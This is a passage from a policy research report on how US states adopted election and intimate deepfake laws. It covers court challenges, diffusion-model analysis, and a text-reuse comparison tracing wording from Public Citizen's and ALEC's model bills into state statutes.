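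AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that Watters also found that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored. But she limited her order to the plaintiffs, citing *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that restricts how far such orders can reach. Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else, so a legislator who checks only which laws are in effect would not notice that Montana had lost in court.

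Challengers of these laws may be learning faster than the legislators who write them. Kohls's lawyers also represent the Montana group. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, won in both California and Hawaii. In August 2026 it turned to New Mexico, asking a federal court in its *Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026) to block the state's disclaimer rules.

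### Did later laws change after the rulings?

If legislators learned from California's defeat, later laws should contain fewer bans, more labelling rules and broader exemptions for satire. Of the 31 states in NCSL's June 2026 count, 28 require disclosure and three prohibit some election deepfakes even with a label. This split is not evidence of a retreat from bans, because the three bans date from 2019 (Texas), 2023 (Minnesota) and 2026 (Maryland), and Maryland's came after the rulings.

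NCSL's 31 states are probably the 33 adopters without Hawaii and Massachusetts, whose laws are no longer in force. If so, 19 of the 31 had adopted laws by the end of 2024, less than three months after the first California ruling. Two of those 19 (11 per cent) chose a ban, compared with one of the 12 later adopters (8 per cent). The difference is negligible. Even an absence of new bans would have meant little, because if each later adopter had an 11 per cent chance of choosing a ban, all 12 would still have chosen disclosure about a quarter of the time.

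Disclosure was already the usual choice before any court had ruled. Eight of the ten laws that Goldberg examined, all passed by April 2024, penalised only unlabelled deepfakes. Legislators already had a model in the rules that require campaigns to say who paid for an ad. At a Michigan hearing, a Department of State official compared the proposed labels to the "paid for by" lines that voters already saw. A state that extends its own campaign rules to deepfakes may end up with much the same law as its neighbour without having looked at the neighbour's law.

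The evidence on satire is even weaker. Montana's commissioner dropped the complaints because the mailers were satire, which suggests that the state's law exempts satire. Montana passed the law in May 2025, seven months after Mendez first blocked California's AB 2839, so its drafters could have been responding to that, or they could just as easily have been following ordinary free speech advice.

Changes between one state's successive bills would be better evidence of legal learning than differences between states' final laws. Eight of the states that adopted laws in 2025 or 2026 had already seen at least one bill fail. Researchers could compare the bills each state considered before and after 2 October 2024, when Mendez first ruled, and record whether legislators had added a satire exemption, narrowed who could sue or replaced a ban with a labeling requirement.

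### Maryland's ban

Maryland passed a ban the May after California's defeat, but its law differs from AB 2839 in ways that match what Mendez had said. In his order, he suggested several narrower laws that California could have written, and Maryland's has something in common with most of them. The table compares his suggestions with the Kansas Press Association's account of Maryland's law.

| The California rulings | Maryland's 2026 law |
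|---|---|
| A state could punish only false speech that causes a recognised legal harm, such as interference with voters | Requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition |
| A state could target false statements about when, where and how to vote | Lets the state's top election administrator ask a court to remove misinformation about voting |
| A state could answer false claims with accurate information | Requires the administrator to correct credible reports of misinformation about voting |
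| AB 2839 punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one | Covers fakes meant to influence how someone votes, which could include flattering ones |
| Federal law protects platforms from liability for their users' posts | Does not allow removal orders against services that host other people's posts |

This is a close match, and Maryland may well have drafted its law around the ruling. Maryland's law does not automatically make it an offence to mislead voters about a candidate, whereas such content was the main target of California's AB 2839. If legislators did work from the ruling, Maryland learned from California even though it chose a ban, and a study that recorded only whether each state chose a ban or a disclosure requirement would miss this.

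There are other explanations for the similarity, however. Maryland's system for reporting election misinformation dates from a 2024 law, so part of the similarity may predate the final California ruling. In 2023, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Maryland ruled against a law on "derogatory reports" about candidates, in a case that Mendez cites. Maryland's drafters could have reached the same design from that decision alone.

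Maryland's law may still be vulnerable because it does not define harm to a voter, and Park objected to similar vagueness in Hawaii's law. If Maryland's drafters were trying to avoid every problem that judges had identified, they did not fix this one.

### What legislators said in hearings

Goldberg's study of committee hearings is the closest thing to a record of what legislators were thinking. Goldberg found 42 hearings in the 14 states that had enacted election deepfake laws before 30 April 2024. Goldberg then excluded New York and Mississippi, which had recordings only of floor debates, and New Mexico and Oregon, whose websites did not work from outside the United States. This left 25 hearings on ten bills. Goldberg coded the transcripts twice, first for the broad risks legislators described and then for what made each one a risk.

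In hearings, legislators mostly talked about voters' access to the truth, their need to know when someone had altered a recording, and campaigns' duty to be honest. They spoke less about foreign interference and damage to candidates' reputations, but the laws concentrate on harm to candidates. Mendez later objected to that focus in AB 2839, so a law closer to the legislators' stated concerns might have been easier to defend.

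Some committees also discussed whether a new law was necessary. In Idaho, members asked why the state couldn't rely on defamation law, and a sponsor replied that candidates would find such a case too hard to win. This exchange could help the state in court, because Park noted in the Hawaii case that the legislative history did not show whether lawmakers had considered less restrictive alternatives. A state that had studied that ruling would discuss alternatives openly and record its reasons. Researchers could look for this in hearings held after January 2026.

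Goldberg's study cannot show whether legislators learned from the courts, because all ten bills became law before the first ruling. It is also weak evidence about whether they learned from other states' results. Goldberg coded for risks, so the findings might not include a legislator's description of how Texas's law had worked.

### How the rulings reached other states

Legislators can learn from a ruling only if they hear about it. Matthews and Boehmke describe research that traces how policies spread through conferences and toolkits for legislators, and NCSL provides this kind of service on deepfakes. It sorts the laws into disclosure requirements and prohibitions, so a legislator can quickly see that bans are rare. Because NCSL serves every state, lessons that spread through it would not be limited to neighboring states.

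Vermont shows how a state can learn from earlier laws. In April 2025, NCSL told a Vermont committee about the first California ruling. On 16 January 2026, a Senate committee added the final judgment, Mendez's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), to its file on the state's deepfake bill, S.23. Vermont's law took effect in March 2026 and, according to NCSL, requires disclosure.

This is the most direct sign that legislators in one state paid attention to what happened to another state's deepfake law, but it doesn't show that the ruling changed anything. If S.23 already required labels, the committee may only have wanted to know how risky the bill was. The committee also had little time to consider Hawaii's defeat, which came two weeks later and was more relevant to a labelling law.

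Other research suggests that states learn selectively. According to Matthews and Boehmke, Nicholson-Crotty and Carley found that policymakers look to states with similar administrative capacity for lessons. Pollert and Mooney found that lawmakers absorb practical lessons about design and implementation, but not symbolic gestures. If Larkin is right that election deepfake laws have been largely symbolic, states have had little of practical use to learn from them apart from the rulings.

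### Failed laws and political reward

Maryland and Vermont both passed laws in 2026 despite California's defeat, and the Massachusetts House approved two bills to replace its expired law. Volden found that states abandon laws that failed in ideologically similar states. If that pattern held here, California's defeat should have discouraged other liberal states most. No adopting state appears to have repealed its law.

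This does not refute Volden. A law that a judge blocks has not necessarily failed as policy, and legislators may think a better draft would survive. The California rulings also come from a single trial judge and do not bind courts in other states, so legislators could reasonably wait for the appeal. Reversals may also take longer. Matthews and Boehmke cite work by Lowry showing that they spread more slowly than adoptions. Some legislatures may have dropped their bills because of the rulings, but in adoption data those states would look the same as states that were never interested.

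Political rewards could also explain why legislators kept passing deepfake laws. A sponsor gets credit when a bill passes, while a court defeat may come a year later and is mainly left to the state's lawyers to handle. However, no study seems to have tested whether sponsors won more votes or better publicity, or whether legislators elsewhere noticed.

Legislators may not have needed another state's example to want a deepfake law, because they could expect it to protect them personally. Idaho's House minority leader, Ilana Rubel, told colleagues that a deepfake "could happen to anybody on this committee", and said that her co-sponsor had been a victim of manipulated media in his last race. In Montana, sitting lawmakers were among the first to complain under the new law.

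Massachusetts could soon provide a better test, since its replacement bills were still pending in the Senate at the time of the last news reports. If senators refer to the rulings and narrow the bills at the points Mendez and Park criticised, that would be much stronger evidence of legal learning than anything so far.

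## Did states imitate the first adopters, or react to the same events?

Legislators passed most deepfake laws with little evidence that earlier ones had worked. They may have followed states they respected, or reacted separately to the same technology and scandals.

### The case for emulation

The argument for emulation is that legislators saw that respected states had acted, that the laws were cheap and popular, and that legislators followed without waiting for evidence of the laws' effects.

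Legislators' own staff and NCSL told them which states had acted, but this knowledge did not always lead to action. Wyoming's committee received the wording of six states' laws in 2024, and Wyoming still has no election deepfake law.

CAID calls election deepfake bills "low-friction", which supports the second premise. The harm is easy to picture, the target is narrow, and legislators can vote for a bill without taking a position on AI regulation in general. States as different as Alabama, Oregon and Wisconsin passed one in the same legislative cycle. The third premise also looks sound, since states kept adopting election laws that apparently no prosecutor had used.

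However, the second and third premises are equally consistent with states reacting to the same events. A legislator who had never heard of Texas's law but had heard a fake recording on the news would also find a deepfake bill cheap and popular, and might also vote for it without evidence. Emulation requires that other states' example changed legislators' minds, and the three premises don't establish that.

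The laws' content gives some reason to doubt that states copied Texas. Texas's 2019 law bans deceptive videos in the 30 days before an election, even if they are labelled. Most of the states that had followed by April 2024 allowed labelled fakes, and the restricted period before an election is now typically 60 to 120 days. California's 2019 law, with its 60-day period, is closer to the later laws. A state could still have imitated Texas's decision to legislate but written a different law.

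### The case for a common shock

The states' response to COVID-19 is a clear example of a reaction to a common shock. *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* recounts that all 50 governors declared states of emergency within days of one another in mid-March 2020. Deepfake laws took years to spread, but even if states were only reacting to events, the legislative calendar would make their adoption slower and more uneven than the emergency declarations.

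Several events could have set off the deepfake laws. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces the technology behind sexual deepfakes from December 2017, when Reddit users put celebrities' faces on nude photos. Early tools required expertise and gave uneven results, but current apps can "nudify" a single photo in minutes. Governing's *AI Being Used to Create Porn Featuring Images of Minors* (2024) reports that more than two dozen students at a New Jersey high school learned that fake nude images of them were circulating among their classmates.

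The table lists the main events alongside laws that came too early to be responses to them.

| Event | Date | Laws it cannot explain |
|---|---|---|
| Image generators and voice-cloning tools reach the public | 2022 and 2023 | The 2019 laws in California, Texas and Virginia |
| Fake nude images circulate at Westfield High School, New Jersey | Autumn 2023 | Minnesota's intimate deepfake law, in force since August 2023 |
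| Robocalls imitate President Biden in New Hampshire | January 2024 | Election laws that Minnesota, Washington and Michigan passed in 2023 |
| Fake images of Taylor Swift spread on social media | January 2024 | Intimate deepfake laws that five states passed in 2023 |
| Users of X create thousands of sexualised images with the chatbot Grok | December 2025 | Intimate deepfake laws in 46 states |

Filing dates are a better test than enactment dates, because a bill enacted after an event may have been filed before it. Among states whose sessions follow the calendar year, CAID counted one deepfake bill in 2022 and 59 in 2023. It links the jump to the release of tools such as ChatGPT, the image generator Stable Diffusion and voice-cloning services. CAID's tracker misses many bills, so the true number for 2022 was probably higher. But missing bills cannot inflate the 2023 count, so legislators must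 have filed dozens of bills before the events of January 2024.

Ballotpedia's totals support the view that interest was already growing before the robocalls. The 294 bills of early 2024 were about ten times the yearly average for 2019 to 2023. But if at least 59 of the roughly 140 bills Ballotpedia counted in those five years came in 2023, and the two trackers count similar bills, then the early 2024 total was at most five times that of the year before.

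The robocalls may still have helped bills to pass. After a scandal, a committee may agree to hold a hearing on a bill that has waited for months. Legislators may also file new bills, and these can pass quickly. Tennessee's ELVIS Act went from introduction to signature in less than three months, so an election bill filed in February 2024 could have become law that spring. Researchers would have to look up when each bill was filed to find out how many of the year's sixteen new election laws began this way.

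Indiana's law on intimate deepfakes had a more local origin. Its author, the Republican state representative Sharon Negele, said she had heard about a high school teacher whose students spread deepfake images of her, and was surprised that prosecutors could not charge them under existing law. Negele also mentioned reading about "incident after incident", but Governing's article does not quote her citing another state's law. Sponsors have good reason to talk about a victim rather than another state's statute, and one sponsor's motive doesn't explain a whole legislature's vote. Still, her account suggests that the shock may have reached many states as a series of local incidents, all made possible by the same technology, in which case it would have no single date.

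### The quiet years after 2019

The surge of 2024 came nearly five years after the 2019 laws, and for more than three of those years no state passed an election deepfake law.

States passed the 2019 laws in response to warnings rather than a scandal. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) collects predictions from politicians, academics and security experts that deepfakes could swing the presidential election. Malicious political deepfakes did not appear during the campaign, which Meneses attributes to stricter rules on social networks, the new laws in California and Texas, the difficulty of making a good fake, and greater public awareness of disinformation.

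Deepfakes were probably absent from 48 states because they were hard to make, while selective editing and plain lies were easier and worked well enough. Laws in the other two states can hardly explain that absence. Legislators elsewhere could therefore have imitated two large states, but they had no visible problem to solve. California had written its own election law to expire at the start of 2023.

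How unusual is such a long pause? Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, provides a benchmark from 81 policies, each adopted by at least ten states. Boushey used the Bass model, which marketing researchers apply to sales of new products. It extends Gray's equation, in which *A* is the share of states that have adopted and *L* is its ceiling, so that the rate of new adoption is

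(*a* + *b* × *A*/*L*) × (*L* − *A*).

Here *a* measures outside influence, such as a federal mandate, which affects states whether or not any other state has acted, and *b* measures how strongly earlier adopters influence the remaining states to adopt. A large *a* makes adoptions rise sharply from the start and then level off, which Boushey calls an R-shaped curve. A large *b* with a small *a* produces a steep S-shaped curve.

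Motorcycle helmet laws, which Congress linked to highway money, had an *a* of 0.31, against an average of 0.02. Amber Alerts, which broadcast news of abducted children, had an *a* of zero and a *b* of 3.0, against an average of 1.03. Restaurant smoking bans spread slowly, with a *b* of 0.19.

Two states had adopted an election deepfake law by the end of 2019, and the total was still two at the end of 2022. If all 50 states could eventually adopt one and only imitation mattered, so that *a* is zero, a *b* of 1.03 would have raised the total to about 24 over those three years. Even the *b* of 0.63 that Boushey estimated for charter school laws would have raised it to about 11.

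A rate as slow as that for smoking bans would have added only one or two states by then, close to the actual number. But the rise from 5 states to 21 during 2024 requires a *b* of about 1.9, ten times as high. Boushey's averages probably overstate how contagious policies usually are, because the sample leaves out those that never reached ten states. The pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short in 2020. Neither explains such a sharp acceleration. Steady imitation of California and Texas therefore does not fit the record, and the arrival of cheap, convincing fakes is the obvious candidate explanation for the change.

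The Bass model would probably not capture this change. It holds *a* constant from the first adoption onwards, so it cannot represent a shock that arrives four years later. Adoption of the election laws was flat for a long time and then rose steeply. Fitting the model to this pattern would produce a high estimate of imitation, even if every state in 2024 had acted independently.

### Amending the laws that states already had

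Sexual deepfakes were a problem throughout the years when few states passed laws against them. Governing cites a 2019 count of nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96 per cent of them nonconsensual pornography of women. Yet only four states had passed an intimate deepfake law by the end of 2022, so harm alone was not enough to make legislators act.

The victims then changed. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who represents victims of nonconsensual pornography, told Governing in 2024 that her firm had seen deepfake cases for about five years, mostly involving celebrities, but that children were now making deepfakes of other children. The national tip line for child exploitation received nearly 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, about fourteen times as many as in 2023, and 440,000 in the first half of 2025, according to *Deepfakes and AI-Generated Intimate Images Involving Minors*, a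 memorandum from Colorado's legislative staff (Vivek, 2026). Such counts depend partly on how hard companies look for this material. Even so, legislators were hearing about a growing problem, which could keep new laws coming for longer than a single scandal would.

Legislators who wanted to act on deepfakes usually had a statute to build on. According to Goldberg, 48 states had laws against revenge pornography by March 2024, up from three ten years earlier. Vivek found that all 50 states had some protection by January 2026, and that many had extended those laws, or their statutes on child sex crimes, to cover deepfakes.

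In 2025, Colorado's Senate Bill 25-288 added computer-generated images to the state's existing crimes of disclosing intimate images without consent. The bill made the offence a felony if the disclosure seriously and imminently threatened the safety of the person depicted or their immediate family. It also expanded the definition of child abuse material to include realistic computer-generated depictions of identifiable children. Victims of intimate deepfakes can sue for their actual losses or $150,000, whichever is greater. Because much of the bill extended existing crimes, legislators did not have to design a new area of law.

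Laws on election deepfakes had a weaker legal basis. States could extend their "paid for by" rules for campaign ads, but restrictions on speech about candidates are vulnerable to constitutional challenges, which have already defeated laws in California and Hawaii.

Existing statutes made intimate deepfake laws easy to pass, but they don't explain the timing as well. Many states had revenge pornography laws for years before they added deepfakes to them. Cheap tools and cases in schools gave states a reason to act.

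They also make emulation harder to detect, because a resemblance between two states' amended laws could date from the earlier wave of revenge pornography laws.

### Which policies spread fast

Boushey (2011) argues in *Incrementalism and Policy Outbreaks in the American States* that slow, careful learning cannot explain policies that spread across the country in a few years. In a 2009 study of 57 policies, the political scientist Sean Nicholson-Crotty found that policies spread fastest when they were technically simple and salient, meaning that the public and the press paid attention to them. Legislators can expect quick credit for such a law, and they have less need for experts or another state's results.

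Boushey's 2012 estimates follow a similar pattern. The eight child welfare policies in the sample had an average *b* of about 1.3, compared with 0.27 for the five professional licensing policies. Protecting children is popular and attracts little organised opposition, while a licensing rule matters mainly to the profession it regulates. These groups are small, and the differences between policy areas were not statistically significant at the usual level.

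Compatibility with existing practice matters too. *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations* (Makse and Volden, 2011) examines 27 criminal justice policies that states adopted between 1973 and 2002. A policy's complexity, its advantage over what it replaced and its fit with past practice all affected how likely states were to adopt it and how much they learned from one another.

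Intimate deepfake laws have nearly all the traits of a fast-spreading policy. They are simple, often protect children, and extend existing crimes. Election deepfake laws are also fairly simple and got plenty of press coverage, but they face opposition from satirists and free speech lawyers. This difference is consistent with the much higher hazard of adoption for intimate deepfake laws in 2025.

The effect of salience is less settled than that of simplicity. *Building a Better Speed Trap* (Mallinson, 2016) replaces the usual division into fast and slow policies with a continuous measure of speed. It confirms that salience and complexity interact. More news coverage went with faster adoption, but greater public concern went with slower adoption of simple policies. *Policy Diffusion Speed* (Menon and Mallinson, 2022) tested the interaction again on a larger database. Complexity pushed the effect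 of salience in a negative direction, but the results varied considerably between the datasets in the database.

Even if these traits reliably predict how quickly states adopt a law, they do not show whether states imitated one another or reacted to the same events. A simple, popular law is as easy to write after a scandal as it is to copy from another state. Fast adoption is mainly evidence that states did not wait to see how earlier laws worked.

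### How far timing can decide

The dates rule out some versions of each account. California and Texas's example was not enough by itself, since more than three years passed before another state followed it. The robocalls and the Taylor Swift images did not start the rise in deepfake bills, which began in 2023, before either event.

Sponsors probably filed most of the election deepfake bills that passed in spring 2024 before any state had enacted one that year, so they could have imitated the five earlier adopters but not each other's laws. New laws elsewhere could still have helped a bill through its final votes.

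Montana, Nevada and North Dakota provide a small test because none of them held a regular session in 2024. If states were reacting to a burst of news that January, interest should have faded by the time these three legislatures met a year later. All three adopted an election law in 2025. Of the 42 other states without a law at the start of 2024, only 16 (38 per cent) adopted one that year. If each of the three late states had had the same chance, all three would have adopted a law about one time in eighteen. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the pressure to act continued after the news coverage faded.

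The test cannot show where that pressure came from. By 2025 the fakes were better and cheaper than a year earlier, which would push states to act even if they ignored each other. But 21 states had also passed election laws by then, which gave hesitant legislatures more examples to follow. Both pressures grew over the same months, so no analysis of adoption dates is likely to separate them.

Later events are even harder to test. When the Grok images spread in December 2025, only four states still lacked an intimate deepfake law, so the scandal could have led to at most four first adoptions, even if it alarmed every legislature in the country. Researchers would have to look at amendments instead.

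A law can also be both a reaction to an event and an imitation of another state. A sponsor may decide to act because of a scandal at a local school, then ask staff to work from another state's statute. The bill's timing would match the scandal, and only its text or the sponsor's account could reveal the borrowing.

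## How much of the wording comes from model bills?

The wording of a law often shows whether its sponsor worked from someone else's text, which adoption dates can't show. Delaware's 2024 election deepfake law follows a model bill from Public Citizen so closely that it repeats the model's drafting mistakes. Legislators in Arizona and New Hampshire began with nearly the same text and rewrote much of it. But Public Citizen apparently assembled most of its model from laws already passed in California, Washington and Minnesota, so a state that used the model was also borrowing from those states.

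Most states didn't use "synthetic media", the term in Public Citizen's model bill. Larkin compared the laws of 18 states and found five main terms for what they regulate. Seven laws use "synthetic media", six use "materially deceptive media" and three use "deepfake". Indiana's law uses "fabricated media", and one of Arizona's two laws uses "digital impersonation". Utah and Wisconsin use the model bill's term but define it differently, as content substantially produced by generative AI.

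### Who writes the model bills

Public Citizen (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that its model legislation "has assisted several state legislatures". Its *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers* offers separate bills on election deepfakes and intimate deepfakes, and others on subjects such as chatbots and health insurance. Legislators can also ask Public Citizen's staff to adapt a bill to their state and support their efforts to pass it.

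Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* requires a label on deceptive deepfakes of candidates or parties within 90 days of an election. It applies to anyone who knew or should have known that the material was a deepfake. Candidates can ask a court to stop distribution, and the state can impose fines of up to $10,000. The model law exempts satire, as well as news coverage that makes clear the material may not be authentic.

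Public Citizen also briefs legislators in person. Its slides for Alaska lawmakers, *A.I. Deepfakes And Chatbots* (2025), recommend a clear definition, an exemption for satire and liability for the distributor. They also report that most of the election bills that failed elsewhere had run out of time. Alaska still has no election deepfake law.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) promotes limited government and free markets. It has more than 2,000 state legislators as members, and businesses and foundations help fund it. Legislators submit draft model bills, and a task force of legislators, companies and policy experts debates them and votes on them. Legislators on ALEC's board give final approval.

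In December 2023 ALEC adopted two model bills on sexual deepfakes. The *Stop Deepfake CSAM Act* (2023) covers material that depicts minors, and the *Stop Non-Consensual Distribution of Intimate Deepfake Media Act* (2023) extends revenge pornography laws to fakes. Both were already available when explicit fakes of Taylor Swift spread online weeks later and legislators wanted a text. In *Protecting Taylor Swift and All Americans from Illegal Deepfakes* (2024), ALEC urged states to adopt both models "without delay".

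Morabito (2026), in *State AI Policy Toolkit*, lists both acts among seven model policies that ALEC recommends to states, and directs legislators to ALEC's policy help desk. None of the seven deals specifically with election deepfakes. ALEC generally opposes broad AI regulation, and Morabito presents the two acts as narrow fixes to existing criminal law.

The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI disclosure rules, also drafts bills for state legislators. Its best-known work concerns AI training data and labels for AI-generated content. Labeling rules overlap with deepfake policy, but they apply to AI companies rather than to the people who spread a fake.

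### How software finds copied text

Researchers who look for borrowing across thousands of bills use software to detect text reuse, meaning shared wording that suggests copying or a common source. A typical search goes like this:

1. The software removes punctuation, capital letters and line numbers. If a bill amends an older statute, researchers should keep only the new words, because otherwise two old statutes may produce the match.
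2. It splits each bill into short overlapping runs of words, perhaps five at a time, and discards pairs of bills that have few runs in common.
3. It searches the remaining pairs for passages that match closely, even if the rest of the two bills is unrelated. This is called local alignment, and biologists use the same method to compare DNA.
4. It scores each passage, adding points for matching words and subtracting points for differences.
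5. It removes or discounts boilerplate, the standard legal language that appears in bills on many subjects.

The usual alignment method, the Smith–Waterman algorithm, fills in a grid with one text along each side. With simple values for matches and differences, the score in each cell is

*H*(*i*, *j*) = the largest of 0, *H*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *s*, *H*(*i* − 1, *j*) − 1 and *H*(*i*, *j* − 1) − 1.

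*H*(*i*, *j*) is the best score for a matching passage that ends at word *i* of one text and word *j* of the other. *s* is 2 if those two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The last two options let the software skip a word in either text, which subtracts one point. The 0 lets it drop a bad match and start again further on.

Washington's bill contains the words "has been intentionally manipulated", and Public Citizen's model contains "has been created or intentionally manipulated". The score rises to 4 after "has been" matches, drops to 2 when the software skips "created or", and ends at 6 after "intentionally manipulated" matches. A search for exact matches would have split the match into two phrases.

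The first 46 words of Washington's definition of synthetic media appear in the model bill in the same order, with only "created or" added. This gives a score of 90 out of 92.

Comparing ALEC's acts with Delaware's election law shows the need to remove boilerplate. The texts deal with different subjects but share thirteen consecutive words about not imposing liability on online services. Legislators put similar clauses in many kinds of bill. Yet this match scores 26, more than three times as much as "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake", a four-word phrase that is much better evidence of copying.

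### Model bills in other fields

In *Text as Policy* (2020), Linder, Desmarais and colleagues tested text reuse as a measure of policy similarity on about 500,000 state bills. They found more shared text between bills whose sponsors had similar ideologies, and between bills that NCSL had classified as covering the same policy. States that shared more text also tended to be linked in inferred networks of policy influence. These results suggest that text reuse does reflect policy similarity, though a high score doesn't show which bill came first.

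Searching for known model bills gives a more direct measure of outside influence. In *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that over eight years legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills, and that more than 2,100 became law. ALEC's models accounted for nearly 2,900 of the bills and more than 600 of the laws. About one in five copied bills passed, both overall and among ALEC's. That is close to the rate for deepfake bills in 2025, so copying gave a bill no obvious advantage.

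Garrett and Jansa (2015), in *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, used shared text to test whether states were copying from each other or from interest groups. They examined laws on self-defence and on insurance coverage for abortion, and found that model legislation was central to how the wording spread. From adoption dates alone, the early states would have appeared to be the source.

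In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) found that legislators relied more on ALEC's model bills when they had few staff and little time to develop policy, particularly if they were already sympathetic to business.

Kim found limited copying between states in AI bills generally, so deepfake laws may follow a different pattern. Only a comparison of the texts would show whether they do.

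### Tracing Public Citizen's wording

Eight phrases in Public Citizen's model are distinctive enough to trace:

- "fundamentally different understanding or impression"
- "generative adversarial network techniques"
- "realistic but false image"
- "created or intentionally manipulated"
- "saying or doing something that did not actually occur"
- "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake" (or "deep fake")
- "or otherwise deceive a voter"
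- "materially deceptive audio or visual media"

The earliest texts in the comparison are the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) and the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1442* (2023), the House companion of the Senate bill that became law in May 2023. The staff summary in the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 5152* (2023) describes a similar two-part definition in the enacted version.

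New Hampshire and Arizona each appear twice because legislators rewrote their bills. The New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1596-FN* (2024) became its statute *Synthetic Media and Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes*. For Arizona, the comparison uses the Senate's version of the Legislature's *Senate Bill 1359* (2024) and the enacted text. The later laws are the Delaware General Assembly's *House Substitute No. 1 for House Bill No. 316* and the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Deceptive and Fraudulent Synthetic Media in Election Communications*.

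Most of these texts compare the impression a fake gives with that of an "unaltered, original version". The table also records whether "the" or "an" comes before that phrase, and whether a fake must meet both parts of the definition or only one.

| Date | Text | Phrases, out of 8 | "The" or "an" | Parts required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | California, enacted | 2 | the | Both |
| January 2023 | Washington, House bill | 3 | the | Both |
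| December 2023 | New Hampshire, as introduced | 7 | the | Either |
| February 2024 | Arizona, Senate version | 7 | an | Either |
| May 2024 | Arizona, enacted | 3 | — | — |
| August 2024 | New Hampshire, in force | 4 | — | — |
| October 2024 | Delaware, enacted | 8 | an | Either |
| July 2025 | Rhode Island, enacted | 3 | the | Both |
| November 2025 | Public Citizen's model, oldest dated copy | 8 | an | Either |

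All eight phrases come from Public Citizen's model, so these counts measure how close each text is to that model, but they cannot show who copied whom. The definition in Minnesota's 2023 law, for example, is unrelated to the model. It covers a recording "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it, and the version Larkin quotes contains none of the eight phrases.

Delaware's law is the closest match to Public Citizen's model bill. Its exemptions refer to "materially deceptive audio or visual media", a term that neither the law nor the model defines. They also refer to "deceptive and fraudulent" deepfakes, although the law defines only "deep fake". Undefined terms like these are strong evidence of copying, because nobody drafting from scratch would have a reason to include them.

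Arizona's Senate version was nearly as close. The House then removed the criminal penalties and the exemptions for news media, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary, *SB 1359*. It also narrowed the definition to fakes that someone "intentionally calculated to mislead a reasonable person". Only three of the eight phrases survived. Researchers who read only enacted laws would miss most of Arizona's borrowing and how much the legislature changed the bill.

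New Hampshire's legislators replaced the model's definition of a deepfake with one that also appears in a fraud bill from the same year, the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1432* (2024), but they didn't update the rest of the text to match. Candidates can sue over a "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake", a term the statute doesn't define. The statute does define "synthetic media", but otherwise uses that term only in its title.

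Rhode Island's definition has the same three phrases as Washington's. On the scoring method above, its opening words score 83 against Washington's bill and 81 against Public Citizen's model, which is too close to identify the source. Smaller details suggest it was Washington's bill, because both states' definitions include the word "the" and require a fake to meet both parts. The rest of Rhode Island's law is closer to the model, with a 90-day window and a label for material "manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence".

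Election officials may have carried the Washington wording to Rhode Island. Washington's secretary of state requested the state's bill, and the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5872* (2025) has the note "(Secretary of State)" below the committee's name. The wording may also have spread through NCSL. Underhill and Kuckuk told Vermont's committee that NCSL runs meetings where legislators exchange information.

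Washington is also a likely source for the phrase that Idaho and Oregon share, "a reasonable person would have from the unaltered, original version". Washington's bill has exactly those words and came more than a year before the two states passed their laws. Both states border Washington, so this may be a case of neighbours influencing each other. The difference between "the" and "an" is weak evidence against Public Citizen's model as the source, however, because drafters often change small words.

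The reference to generative adversarial networks is more distinctive. This technique, introduced in 2014, trains one neural network to make fakes and another to detect them. Newer image generators mostly use other methods, so a drafter starting from scratch in 2024 had little reason to mention it. Larkin found the term in the laws of Washington, Idaho, Hawaii, New Hampshire and Delaware, none of which defines it. Rhode Island added the term in 2025.

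### Where Public Citizen got its wording

The definitions in Washington's bill and Public Citizen's model are almost identical, and the dates suggest that the model's came from Washington's. Washington's bill dates from January 2023. When Public Citizen (2023) launched its tracker of election deepfake bills that November, it listed Washington among five states that already had laws but did not mention a model. The earliest dated mention of one is in a press release from Public Citizen (2024) on 22 January 2024.

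Leftover words in Public Citizen's model bill support the same conclusion. California's 2019 law defines "materially deceptive audio or visual media" and then uses the term in its exemptions. The model uses the term in nearly the same exemptions but never defines it. Public Citizen must have taken this passage from California's law or from a text that already followed it.

The model bill's penalties seem to come from Minnesota's criminal law, which sets higher penalties for someone who breaks it "within five years of one or more prior convictions" or who intends to cause violence or bodily harm. The model has the same tiers, but the wording about convictions does not fit there because the model imposes only civil fines, which do not produce convictions.

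These matches are much easier to explain if Public Citizen combined three existing laws than if three states each took a different part of an unpublished model. Washington's drafters may have used an older text, but probably not Public Citizen's model.

Public Citizen also changed the definition it borrowed from Washington, which covers a fake only if it both depicts something that never happened and gives a different impression from the unaltered original. A video generated from scratch has no original, so its maker could argue that Washington's definition doesn't apply. Under Public Citizen's version, meeting either condition is enough. Delaware's law includes this improvement along with the mistakes.

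It is less clear whether New Hampshire's bill came from the model, because its text is dated 15 December 2023, five weeks before the first known mention of the model. Its sponsors may have had an early copy, or Public Citizen may have based its model on their bill. An early copy is more likely. The bill lets candidates sue over a violation of "paragraph (b)", but its prohibition is in paragraph II, which suggests that someone adapted it from a text with different numbering.

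### ALEC's definition

The definition in ALEC's model bill, the Stop Deepfake CSAM Act, is also older than the bill. It covers visual media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable observer to be an authentic record" of a person's speech, conduct or likeness. The same phrase appears in the Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act, which Senator Ben Sasse introduced in December 2018 and Congress never passed.

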